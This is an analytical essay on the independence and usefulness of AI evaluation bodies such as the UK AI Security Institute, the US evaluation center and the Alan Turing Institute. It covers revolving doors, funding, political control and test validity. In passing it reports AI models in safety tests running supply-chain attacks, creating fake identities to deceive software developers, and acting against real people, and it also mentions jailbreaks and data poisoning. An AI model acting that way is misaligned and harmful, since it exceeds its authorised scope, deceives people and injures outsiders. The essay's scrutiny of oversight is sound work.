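Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave for firms that defend clients against it. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later left for law firms had generally brought stronger cases, judged by measures such as the damages recovered and whether the SEC pursued the chief executive. If they had been courting future employers through leniency, their cases should have been weaker. The researchers concluded that the lawyers were mainly showing off their skill, though they found some signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

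*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This suggests that examiners were trying to improve their job prospects, without any deal with a particular employer. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, so better inventions probably don't explain the extra grants.

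Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an outside job makes credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, less accurate. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings of companies that later hired them with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts had rated their future employers too generously, but not the other companies they covered. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's who assessed complex bundles of loans. The more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks, and analysts' work tended to be more accurate when their prospects of such a job were better.

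These findings are consistent once we consider who is hiring and why. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer wants someone who can win cases, and the firm wasn't the one the SEC sued. A company seeking a patent or a good credit rating benefits directly when the person judging it is generous. An AI tester who joins a frontier laboratory is closer to the patent examiner than to the lawyer, because there are only a few such laboratories and she may have tested the one that hires her.

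A laboratory's safety team needs people who can find faults, and it sees a tester's work even when the public doesn't. A tester can therefore impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw and reporting it privately. Her career then gives her reason both to test thoroughly and to be discreet about the results. The four studies cannot separate these motives, because the SEC lawsuits, patents and ratings they examined were all public. If an evaluator can keep its findings confidential, a staff of excellent, ambitious testers might make models safer and still leave the public poorly informed.

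If the hope of a job in industry makes people do better work, as the favourable results suggest, a cooling-off rule that delays such a move will remove some of that motive along with the temptation to favour a future employer.

### Money: who pays for what

Unlike an auditor paid by its client, AISI gets its core budget from the government. But companies contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI leads for outside research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the fund's original backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026. In February 2026, AISI announced the fund's first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

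This money doesn't pay for tests of OpenAI's models, and it is useful for a company to finance AI safety research. The risk is indirect. AISI will want donors to contribute to the next round, and outside researchers who hope for grants may hesitate to criticise the donors. Many of Wei's interviewees worried about this kind of influence. Showing that it has happened here would require finding projects that the fund rejected or changed because a donor disliked them.

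How a company funds an evaluator matters more than whether it does, because a company can decline to renew a donation after a bad report but cannot cut a compulsory levy. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that a full regulatory system for AI might need fees or levies on industry, as in pharmaceuticals and finance, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

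Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, go further and call for sustained funding from outside the industry. They interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, and concluded that such funding would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change. The monitors they propose would rely largely on public material, such as conversations that users share online, and the most promising methods would need no help from AI companies. Outside funding would therefore make these monitors much more independent of the industry. It would do less for AISI, which would still have to ask companies for access to new models.

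### Research partners and investors

AISI also does research with companies. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training data. It has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and its partnership with Microsoft covers safeguard testing and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

Joint research gives both the evaluator and the company a stake in the project's success, and the company may steer it by offering data on some questions and not on others. But joint research can also produce findings that reflect badly on the industry. AISI's data-poisoning study with Anthropic found that these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed, and this would have been harder for AISI to learn without Anthropic's cooperation.

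The British government's broader agreements with AI companies mix safety with commerce. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in British AI infrastructure, the use of OpenAI's technology in public services, and the exchange of technical information with AISI. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The technology secretary, whose department included AISI, signed for Britain.

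Here the pressure on an evaluator would come through its own minister. A minister who hopes that OpenAI will build data centres in Britain has a reason to dislike a report that embarrasses the company, even if OpenAI never complains. The memorandum is evidence of that mixed motive, but it doesn't show that anyone has traded a test result for an investment.

AISI could acquire a commercial role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check and certify AI systems. The government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms seeking public contracts, which they acknowledge would need a political decision to widen its mandate. The wider role might make AISI more independent, because it would be useful in ways that don't require early access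 to frontier models. But AISI would also be promoting an industry that hopes to sell its services to the companies AISI tests.

### AISI's critical findings

The best evidence against capture is AISI's published work on the companies it depends on. In its system card, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

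The results of AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercise were less flattering. In the simulations, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes set out to attack outside targets by corrupting open-source software, which many other programs rely on. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities to deceive the software's developers, and made honest contributions first to gain their trust. According to the system card, it did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

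The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the unfavourable comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in its own report on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from that report. The system card's summary of AISI's findings included no comparison with earlier models on this test. AISI may not have finished the comparison by then, since the card mentions follow-up experiments. Readers on launch day saw OpenAI's claim of improvement without the AISI result that most directly challenged it.

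OpenAI's claim and AISI's finding can both be true, because ordinary coding work and a frustrating hacking exercise may bring out different behaviour. AISI also warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that this might have affected what it did. Still, AISI published a result that ran against the company's main message about its most important product. OpenAI did not respond by ending this kind of cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a newer model, again tested without its cyber safeguards.

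The August disclosure that AI agents had taken action against real people during an AISI test also embarrassed companies. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI ran the test 122 times and found problems in ten runs, with 19 instances of an agent going rogue. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The disclosure is weaker evidence of independence than the Astra report, because the incident affected outsiders who might have exposed it themselves, and because it was AISI's own safety failure as well as the models'.

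These publications rule out the crudest form of capture, in which an evaluator never says anything a powerful company would dislike. They are weaker evidence about the cases where an evaluator is most tempted to stay silent. The Astra report appeared after the launch, and OpenAI had already published much of the bad news, so AISI's silence would have helped the company fairly little. A company would benefit far more from silence about a finding that could delay a launch, and AISI and the company may be the only ones who know about it.

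Suppose an evaluator makes 40 serious findings in a year and publishes ten. It might withhold the other 30 because they would help attackers, or because the company fixed the faults before anyone could exploit them. Or it might withhold 25 for those reasons and five because the company objected. Outsiders would see the same ten findings either way, and all ten could be highly critical.

AISI's own output shows how limited the public record is. CEPA reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. The titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 include evaluations of named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. They include no evaluation of a named model from Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although both have agreements with AISI. A reader of the blog cannot tell whether results for these two companies' models are in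 reports that cover several models or in the companies' own documents, whether the companies negotiated more privacy, or whether AISI found nothing it considered worth a separate report.

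## How does an evaluation body drift into research that nobody uses?

An evaluator can resist industry influence, do sound research and publish all its findings, yet still have no effect because the work arrives too late. *How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay on Alec Muffett's blog (2025), describes a British official who asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for technical analysis related to Covid during the pandemic. The institute took 18 months to deliver it, by which time the pandemic was over. The official, who had a technical background, believed that a competent team could have finished in one month. This is one anonymous person's account.

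*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues, 2003) examined efforts to apply science to environmental and development problems. It concluded that research is more likely to influence decisions when potential users find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible research has sound evidence and arguments. Salient research helps with a decision the user faces and arrives in time for it. Legitimate research comes from a process that users consider fair, unbiased and respectful of people with different values and interests.

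The Covid analysis may have been credible and legitimate, but it came too late to be salient. Cash and colleagues also found that improving research in one of these ways often harms it in another. For example, an extra year of checking can make a finding more credible but delay it until it is too late to use.

### One evaluation, three users

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models will help people commit crimes. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, AISI worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle money without a company's auditors noticing. Some questions were plainly harmful, and others could have come from someone with a legitimate purpose. The testers reworded these to create a large set, which they put to a variety of models. Another language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial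 or a refusal. A large number of substantial answers suggests that a company has not trained its model well enough to refuse.

The table applies the three conditions to three people who might use the results. The judgements are illustrative.

| User and decision | Credible? | Salient? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company engineer deciding whether to retrain a model before release | Yes, if human experts agree with the automatic grades | Yes, because the answers show where the training has gaps | Yes, if rival companies face the same questions |
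| A Home Office official deciding how many fraud investigators to fund | Yes, on the same condition | Hardly, because the test does not measure how much crime will rise | Probably, since government bodies helped write the questions |
| An MP deciding whether the law should limit what models may answer | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, because the test shows how often models comply but not what harm follows | Doubtful, if officials alone chose which requests count as criminal |

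The engineer can act on the results the same afternoon, but the official learns almost nothing from them. Whether research is too abstract therefore depends on the decision it is meant to inform, and an evaluator that does not know which decision that is cannot tell whether its work is useful.

### How the drift starts

Universities promote researchers largely for their publications and grants, so a scientist who hopes to return to a university has a reason to prefer projects that lead to papers. A confidential memo that persuades a minister not to buy an unsafe system may do more good than a paper, but she cannot list it on her CV. This problem is worse for AI evaluators because secrecy often prevents them from publishing their most useful work. For example, AISI's public agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science (scientific abilities that could serve both medicine and weapons).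 AISI can partly offset this problem by promoting its own staff for work that outsiders never see.

Evaluators also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Once AISI has written its questions about crime, it can count refusals automatically for each new model. To find out whether a model makes people more capable of committing crimes, it would have to recruit volunteers, give some of them the model and others only a search engine, and ask experts to mark their work. AISI plans studies of this kind. Until it finishes them, it can offer the refusal rate, which a busy official may mistake for a measure of the danger.

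Another cause is that no official has to respond to the evaluator's reports. Suppose a law required a regulator to answer each report within 30 days. If the reports were no help, the regulator would soon complain, and the evaluator would learn what to change. Without such a requirement, the evaluator may hear nothing back, whether or not a report was useful. Its researchers will then probably listen more to other researchers, who do respond.

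Slow research loses value as models improve. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, if the best model can complete a one-hour task when a study begins, the best model six months later can complete tasks of about 1.7 hours. If the study takes 18 months, the figure is nearly five hours. Critics also complained that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, were too slow. Delay matters less for findings that apply to many models, such as why a whole class of safeguards fails.

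Finally, an institute can avoid trouble by publishing general findings. In the same announcement, the government reported that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied across companies. It did not name the companies that did worse, which a hospital choosing between two models would need to know. But a company that receives an unfavourable verdict on its product may dispute the method or complain to a minister, whereas nobody in particular has a reason to contest a general trend. AISI does publish some critical verdicts on named models, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but a smaller institute with fewer allies might find that harder.

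### Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim it measures. AISI's crime test has good construct validity as a measure of whether models answer criminal requests, but little as a measure of how far AI will increase crime. AISI acknowledges that its tests so far have covered only single exchanges in text and have measured only whether the model complies.

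In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a 2024 working paper on general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues argued that evaluations often fail as proxies for real-world risk. In their example, Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they could do cheaply with a little further training. The test therefore did not cover the version of the model that a determined criminal would use.

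Internal validity concerns whether a result is true even within the test itself. Rewording a question can change a model's score substantially, and one set of difficult science questions gave noticeably different results over ten runs of the same test. A test without internal validity also lacks construct validity, because its scores partly reflect chance or wording.

More recent evaluations have reduced some of these problems. By December 2025, according to the government, AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The government also reported that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The second finding is more informative about risk, because someone can know facts about a virus without being able to grow one.

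AISI has also made its cyber tests more realistic, moving from The Last Ones to Zero Energy. But a more realistic test is not necessarily more valid if a model can still tell that it is in a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was.

Low construct validity is a particularly dangerous form of abstraction because the research looks relevant. An official deciding how many investigators to hire knows that a paper on statistical theory won't help her, but she might act on a chart of "criminal misuse" scores even if they don't measure actual misuse. Fixing the problem usually takes a longer and more expensive study, which may not be finished until after she has decided.

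### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a research institute, not an evaluation body, but it is the most instructive British case because reviewers and ministers have argued for years about whether its work is useful. The government announced it in the 2014 Budget as a data science institute, with £42 million over five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick as the founding universities. The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 at the government's request.

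The founding arrangement gave the universities a lot of influence. Academics who became fellows kept their university jobs and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. The universities also expected a return on their money. According to the essay on Muffett's blog, the five founders contributed £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, while newer partners contributed £8 million and received less than £4 million. A current staff member complained that "the academics just have no skin in the game".

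The essay relies heavily on anonymous insiders and is hostile throughout, but an independent panel made a milder version of the same criticism in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research, but also found that nobody had defined how the institute should work for government, and that its internal structures stopped it responding quickly to some official requests. The panel thought that advising government would need different staffing, and concluded that the governance set up with the founding universities now hindered the institute's national role.

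The panel thought better of the institute's Covid work than the official who waited 18 months did. It praised a health data laboratory that the institute ran with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about the disease, and said the laboratory had clearly made an impact. Both accounts could be right, because the institute may have helped some officials more than others. Jean Innes, then the chief executive, welcomed the review and said the institute had already updated its constitution to meet the panel's requirements.

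The most damaging criticism was that the institute had missed large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to the essay, the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023, and its 66-page strategy that year mentioned large language models once. In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague recommended winding the institute down. They wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI, as Times Higher Education reported.

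The institute's senior researchers replied that large language models had taken the world by surprise. That defence is partly fair, because the government's AI Council had also left them out of its 2021 roadmap. But British national newspapers had reported in 2019 that OpenAI was holding back an early model, GPT-2, and a national institute should notice such things before most people do. By September 2023, about ten months after ChatGPT appeared, the institute was submitting evidence on large language models to a House of Lords committee (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

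In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute demanding that it focus on defence and national security. He had considerable leverage because the government provided most of the institute's £45 million income in the year to March 2024, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. The article also reports that Kyle wanted the institute to depend less on public money from 2026–27. Also in July 2025, a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, called for the government to dismantle the institute and rebuild it, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

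The institute agreed to "step up" its defence work, Times Higher Education reported in August (*Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). Its leaders said they would continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims or other funders' interests, and that they wanted to do science that industry or a single university could not or would not do. By mid-September Innes had resigned and Kyle had lost his post in a reshuffle (Times Higher Education, *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). The government kept up the pressure, and Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that the institute had made progress but still had to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a more focused model (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

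In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC, announced the results of another review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but says strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reports that a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May. UKRI asked for a plan by September. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress".

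Two reviews, more than two years apart, praised the science but doubted that the institute was directing it well. That supports a charge of academic abstraction, but "strategic alignment" is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it depends on what the government wants. A critical opinion article in UnHerd (2025) gives online safety and health inequality as examples of work that Kyle thought the institute should not be doing. An internet regulator or a health service could use such research. The institute's Project Bluebird developed an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials with Britain's air traffic service. The project had an obvious user, although it is not clearly defence work.

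### University hosts and a government platform

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which is part of the same institute, complicates any argument from the institute's record that governments should keep universities away from AI evaluation. The centre brings researchers together with policymakers, and the EPSRC panel singled it out for its impact. The essay on Muffett's blog, which approves of little else at the institute, praises the centre's specific advice and its attention to frontier research. The centre belongs to a defence and security programme with its own team and agenda and close ties to the intelligence agencies. The programme therefore had people waiting for its work and staff whose main job was to do it, even though universities backed its parent institute.

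A university host like Singapore's can recruit specialists easily, and a minister may find it harder to suppress academic work than a report by civil servants. But it also exposes the institute to academic incentives. Whether these dominate will depend on details that an organisation chart doesn't show, such as who decides on promotions and whether an official has asked for the research.

In July 2026, NIST, which hosts the American evaluation center, introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The scores should be more credible if developers have not seen the data, and using the same data for every model would make comparisons fairer.

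But a common platform can be as abstract as any academic paper. A government department buying software to process benefit claims needs to know how well models do that task. If NIST grades a different task, even a very accurate score may be little help. A measurement agency also has an incentive to choose areas where people can agree on the right answer, and many of the hardest decisions about AI concern other areas.

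### Who uses AISI's work?

AISI was partly a response to this problem. According to the essay on Muffett's blog, ministers were dissatisfied with the universities' advice and eager for a body closer to the frontier companies. AISI's research agenda lists three ways its work is supposed to have an effect: telling governments about risks, turning findings into international standards and practices, and helping companies make their models safer.

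The evidence is strongest for companies. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI had been working with companies on these safeguards, but the companies had their own reasons to improve them, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement AISI caused. GPT-5 is better evidence, because AISI found specific flaws and OpenAI fixed them before release.

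Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running evaluations. A new institute that adopts Inspect can spend its first months testing models instead of writing software. This is a real benefit, but it does not show that anyone uses AISI's findings, and evaluators can also use Inspect to run irrelevant tests.

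The effect on government is harder to trace. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, brought together two years of test results, including a rise in models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The government said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations, and was neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. There is a good argument for this restraint, because readers who dislike a recommendation may start to distrust the measurements too. But somebody still has to work out how the results bear on a particular decision. An energy regulator who reads that models complete around half of apprentice-level cyber tasks still doesn't know whether to make power companies change their security.

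In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found its work "disconnected from regulatory action" and called for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The criticism is mainly of the system around AISI, but the lack of a regulator could still make AISI's research more abstract over time, because AISI has no enforcement staff asking what evidence they would need to intervene.

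The October 2026 budget package that promised AISI more money also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The package shows that ministers take these risks seriously and value AISI. It is weaker evidence that they use its findings, since a government can fund an institute without reading its reports. Better evidence would be a decision that changed after a particular AISI result, such as a department cancelling a purchase or a regulator tightening a security rule.

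### Telling abstraction from basic research

Some research with no immediate use later turns out to be essential. AISI's early cyber results, for example, required no urgent action, but the tests gave it the methods and earlier measurements it needed to recognise how quickly models were improving. The Alan Turing Institute's failure over language models is another reason not to judge research by its immediate use. In 2019 those models had few practical applications, and an institute that studied only its customers' current problems could easily have missed them.

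A research director can distinguish useful basic research from abstraction, at least roughly, by asking which future decision the work might improve. Let p be the chance that someone will face that decision, q the chance that the finding would change it for the better, and G the benefit if it did. The project is worth funding if

p × q × G > C

where C is its cost. The projects and figures below are invented.

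| Project | p | q | G | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another test to confirm a well-known weakness in a current model | 90% | 1% | £50m | £450,000 | £1m |
| A way to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement | 10% | 40% | £500m | £20m | £5m |
| A general index of how persuasive models are, with no particular user | 2% | 5% | £100m | £100,000 | £1m |

How long a project takes to become useful is a poor guide to whether it is too abstract. The test of a current model concerns a decision that someone will almost certainly face, but it adds too little to what people already know. The work on international agreements will probably never be needed, but it is the best use of resources because it would matter so much if it were.

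Nobody can estimate these quantities accurately, and an ambitious researcher can imagine a future decision to justify almost any project. The director can make such justifications harder by asking the researcher to write down who would use the finding, what result would change that person's mind and what would have to happen first. She can then show the answers to the proposed user. If an official at the Home Office says no result of the study would affect her budget, the researcher should change the study or find another user. Setting a review date also helps, because a decision that seemed likely two years ago may no longer be.

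The Alan Turing Institute had chosen three broad challenges, in defence, the environment and health. In 2023 an EPSRC panel noted that the institute's evidence did not set out how it would carry out its strategy or what outputs and outcomes it expected. The research could still have been useful, but the institute's funders had no way to recognise failure before they had paid for it.

This method will reject some good research, since nobody can name in advance who will use an unforeseen discovery. A university can support such work for its own sake. An evaluation body has fewer people, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff. They still want it to take on ambitious research into AI verification and ways of tracing what AI agents do. The British government could plausibly use verification research, because it plans to seek an international agreement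 on AI and would need a way to check whether other countries were keeping to it.

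## Can the government itself distort the findings?

A minister could forbid an evaluator to publish a report even if the law gave the evaluator every model it wanted, taxpayers met all its costs, and none of its staff had ever worked for an AI company. Ministers might dislike a finding because they have just bought the model tested for the tax office, or have told voters that it was safe.

Political control occurs when the government of the day steers an evaluation body's tests, findings or publications. In regulatory capture, industry steers them, although a company can also work through a minister. Political control is harder than capture to distinguish from ordinary democratic direction, because elected ministers are entitled to set a public body's priorities and budget.

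After the Covid pandemic, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tried to define when political involvement in federal health agencies becomes interference. GAO's *CARES Act* (2023) says this happens when the involvement aims to undermine an agency's impartiality or professional judgment. The experts GAO consulted thought a politician could properly press an agency to speed up or prioritize a project, but should not distort the science behind a decision.

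That definition depends on motive, which politicians rarely admit. It may be easier to ask whether the minister would have given the same order if the test had produced the opposite result. The table applies this question to invented cases.

| What the minister does | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for tests of cyber abilities before tests of persuasion | Ordinary direction | She does not know the results yet |
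| Withholds the working details of an attack, whichever company's model produced it | Ordinary direction | The rule protects the public whatever the result |
| Has a result softened because it embarrasses her own policy | Political control | She would have published a good result |
| Has a result softened because a company threatens to cancel an investment | Political control and regulatory capture | She does the steering, but the company causes it |

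### A new mission for the American center

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained why he was renaming the US AI Safety Institute. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators in the name of national security, and promised to end this. The renamed center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and serve as industry's main contact in government, arranging testing and joint research. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

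Most of this is ordinary government direction. An elected government changed the mission openly and did not aim the change at any particular finding. But staff who must both promote an industry and find faults in its products have a reason to be lenient, even without pressure from a minister. The word "demonstrable" could also narrow their work. Testers can easily demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but might need months of research to learn whether it would deceive its overseers.

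### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, and replaced him within days. Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

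If the Post's account is right, hostility to Anthropic explains Burns's removal better than concern about conflicts of interest does. The center tests Anthropic's models, so keeping the company's former staff out of the job could be a reasonable guard against capture. But the center also tests OpenAI's models, and Burns had worked at both companies. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety that summer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

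Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department expected to announce a successor within weeks but had not done so by November. The head of NIST has been acting director in the meantime, on top of his main job. A director who can lose the post in days, or holds it only until someone else arrives, is poorly placed to refuse an order from the White House.

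### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. The pause came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

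A report that explains how testers bypassed a safeguard can help an attacker do the same. That is a serious reason for some secrecy, but a weaker one for halting model reports altogether. Two months earlier, AISI had published Mythos Preview's scores on its simulated attack, and a reader could not learn from them how to break into a company.

The pause covered reports in general, so it does not look like an attempt to hide one embarrassing result. Its length is harder to explain, because the White House declared the order's testing framework final on 3 August, yet the center was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News. Other parts of the order may have been unfinished, but the administration has not said when the reports will resume.

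The center did make exceptions. In July it published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST has also published the center's draft on measuring uplift.

If an evaluator regularly published bad news about foreign models and kept quiet about domestic ones, that would be strong evidence of political control. One joint report doesn't establish such a pattern. Anyone can also download Kimi K3, so keeping its abilities secret would have protected little. A complaint from Khanna points the other way, since the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan, however, had told the center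 to study them and publish "as appropriate".

AI companies do not seem to have asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before the Journal's story. American companies may still benefit when the government keeps their models' faults private, but that alone does not show that they caused the policy.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's public reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, both directors' departures and the removal of documents about the center's testing agreements. Transformer reports that the removal happened in May and that the web page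 had covered agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order behind the pause, signed by President Trump on 2 June, gives security agencies the main role in judging the cyber abilities of frontier models. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it and when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

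Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes giving a role to federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would provide a check that is independent of industry but less independent of the government,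 because the centers Liu names already work under contract to the Defense Department.

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the finished framework, its measures or the date when companies would start using it. The framework applies only to closed models, which developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

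Officials briefed a group of invited companies. Semafor reported concern in the industry that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The selective briefings could also make capture easier, because companies that know how the government measures danger can argue for a more lenient measure without objections from outside scientists, who haven't seen it.

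### Closer to the White House

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement is hard to challenge because it may leave no written instruction. It could also be harmless, since White House staff need to know what government testers have found.

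The best argument for closeness comes from an episode that summer, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawmakers complained, CyberScoop reports, that the company and the administration then negotiated in private for 18 days. They said the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow "jailbreak finding".

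The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer found that these tests had little apparent influence on the outcome, and that it depended on rival officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. A director with regular access to the White House might have persuaded them to act more narrowly.

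Closer ties might also bring the center more money and more secret information. Transformer put its total funding for 2026 at only about $15 million, even with part of a government loan included. The NSA also knows things about real attacks that a measurement agency does not. In the letter asking for publication to continue, Budd also argued for letting the NSA and the center work together.

Britain has kept AISI close to the government while making findings public. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer judged that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart. It also found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by the center. This comparison may understate the center's work, since the center could have reported vulnerabilities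 privately.

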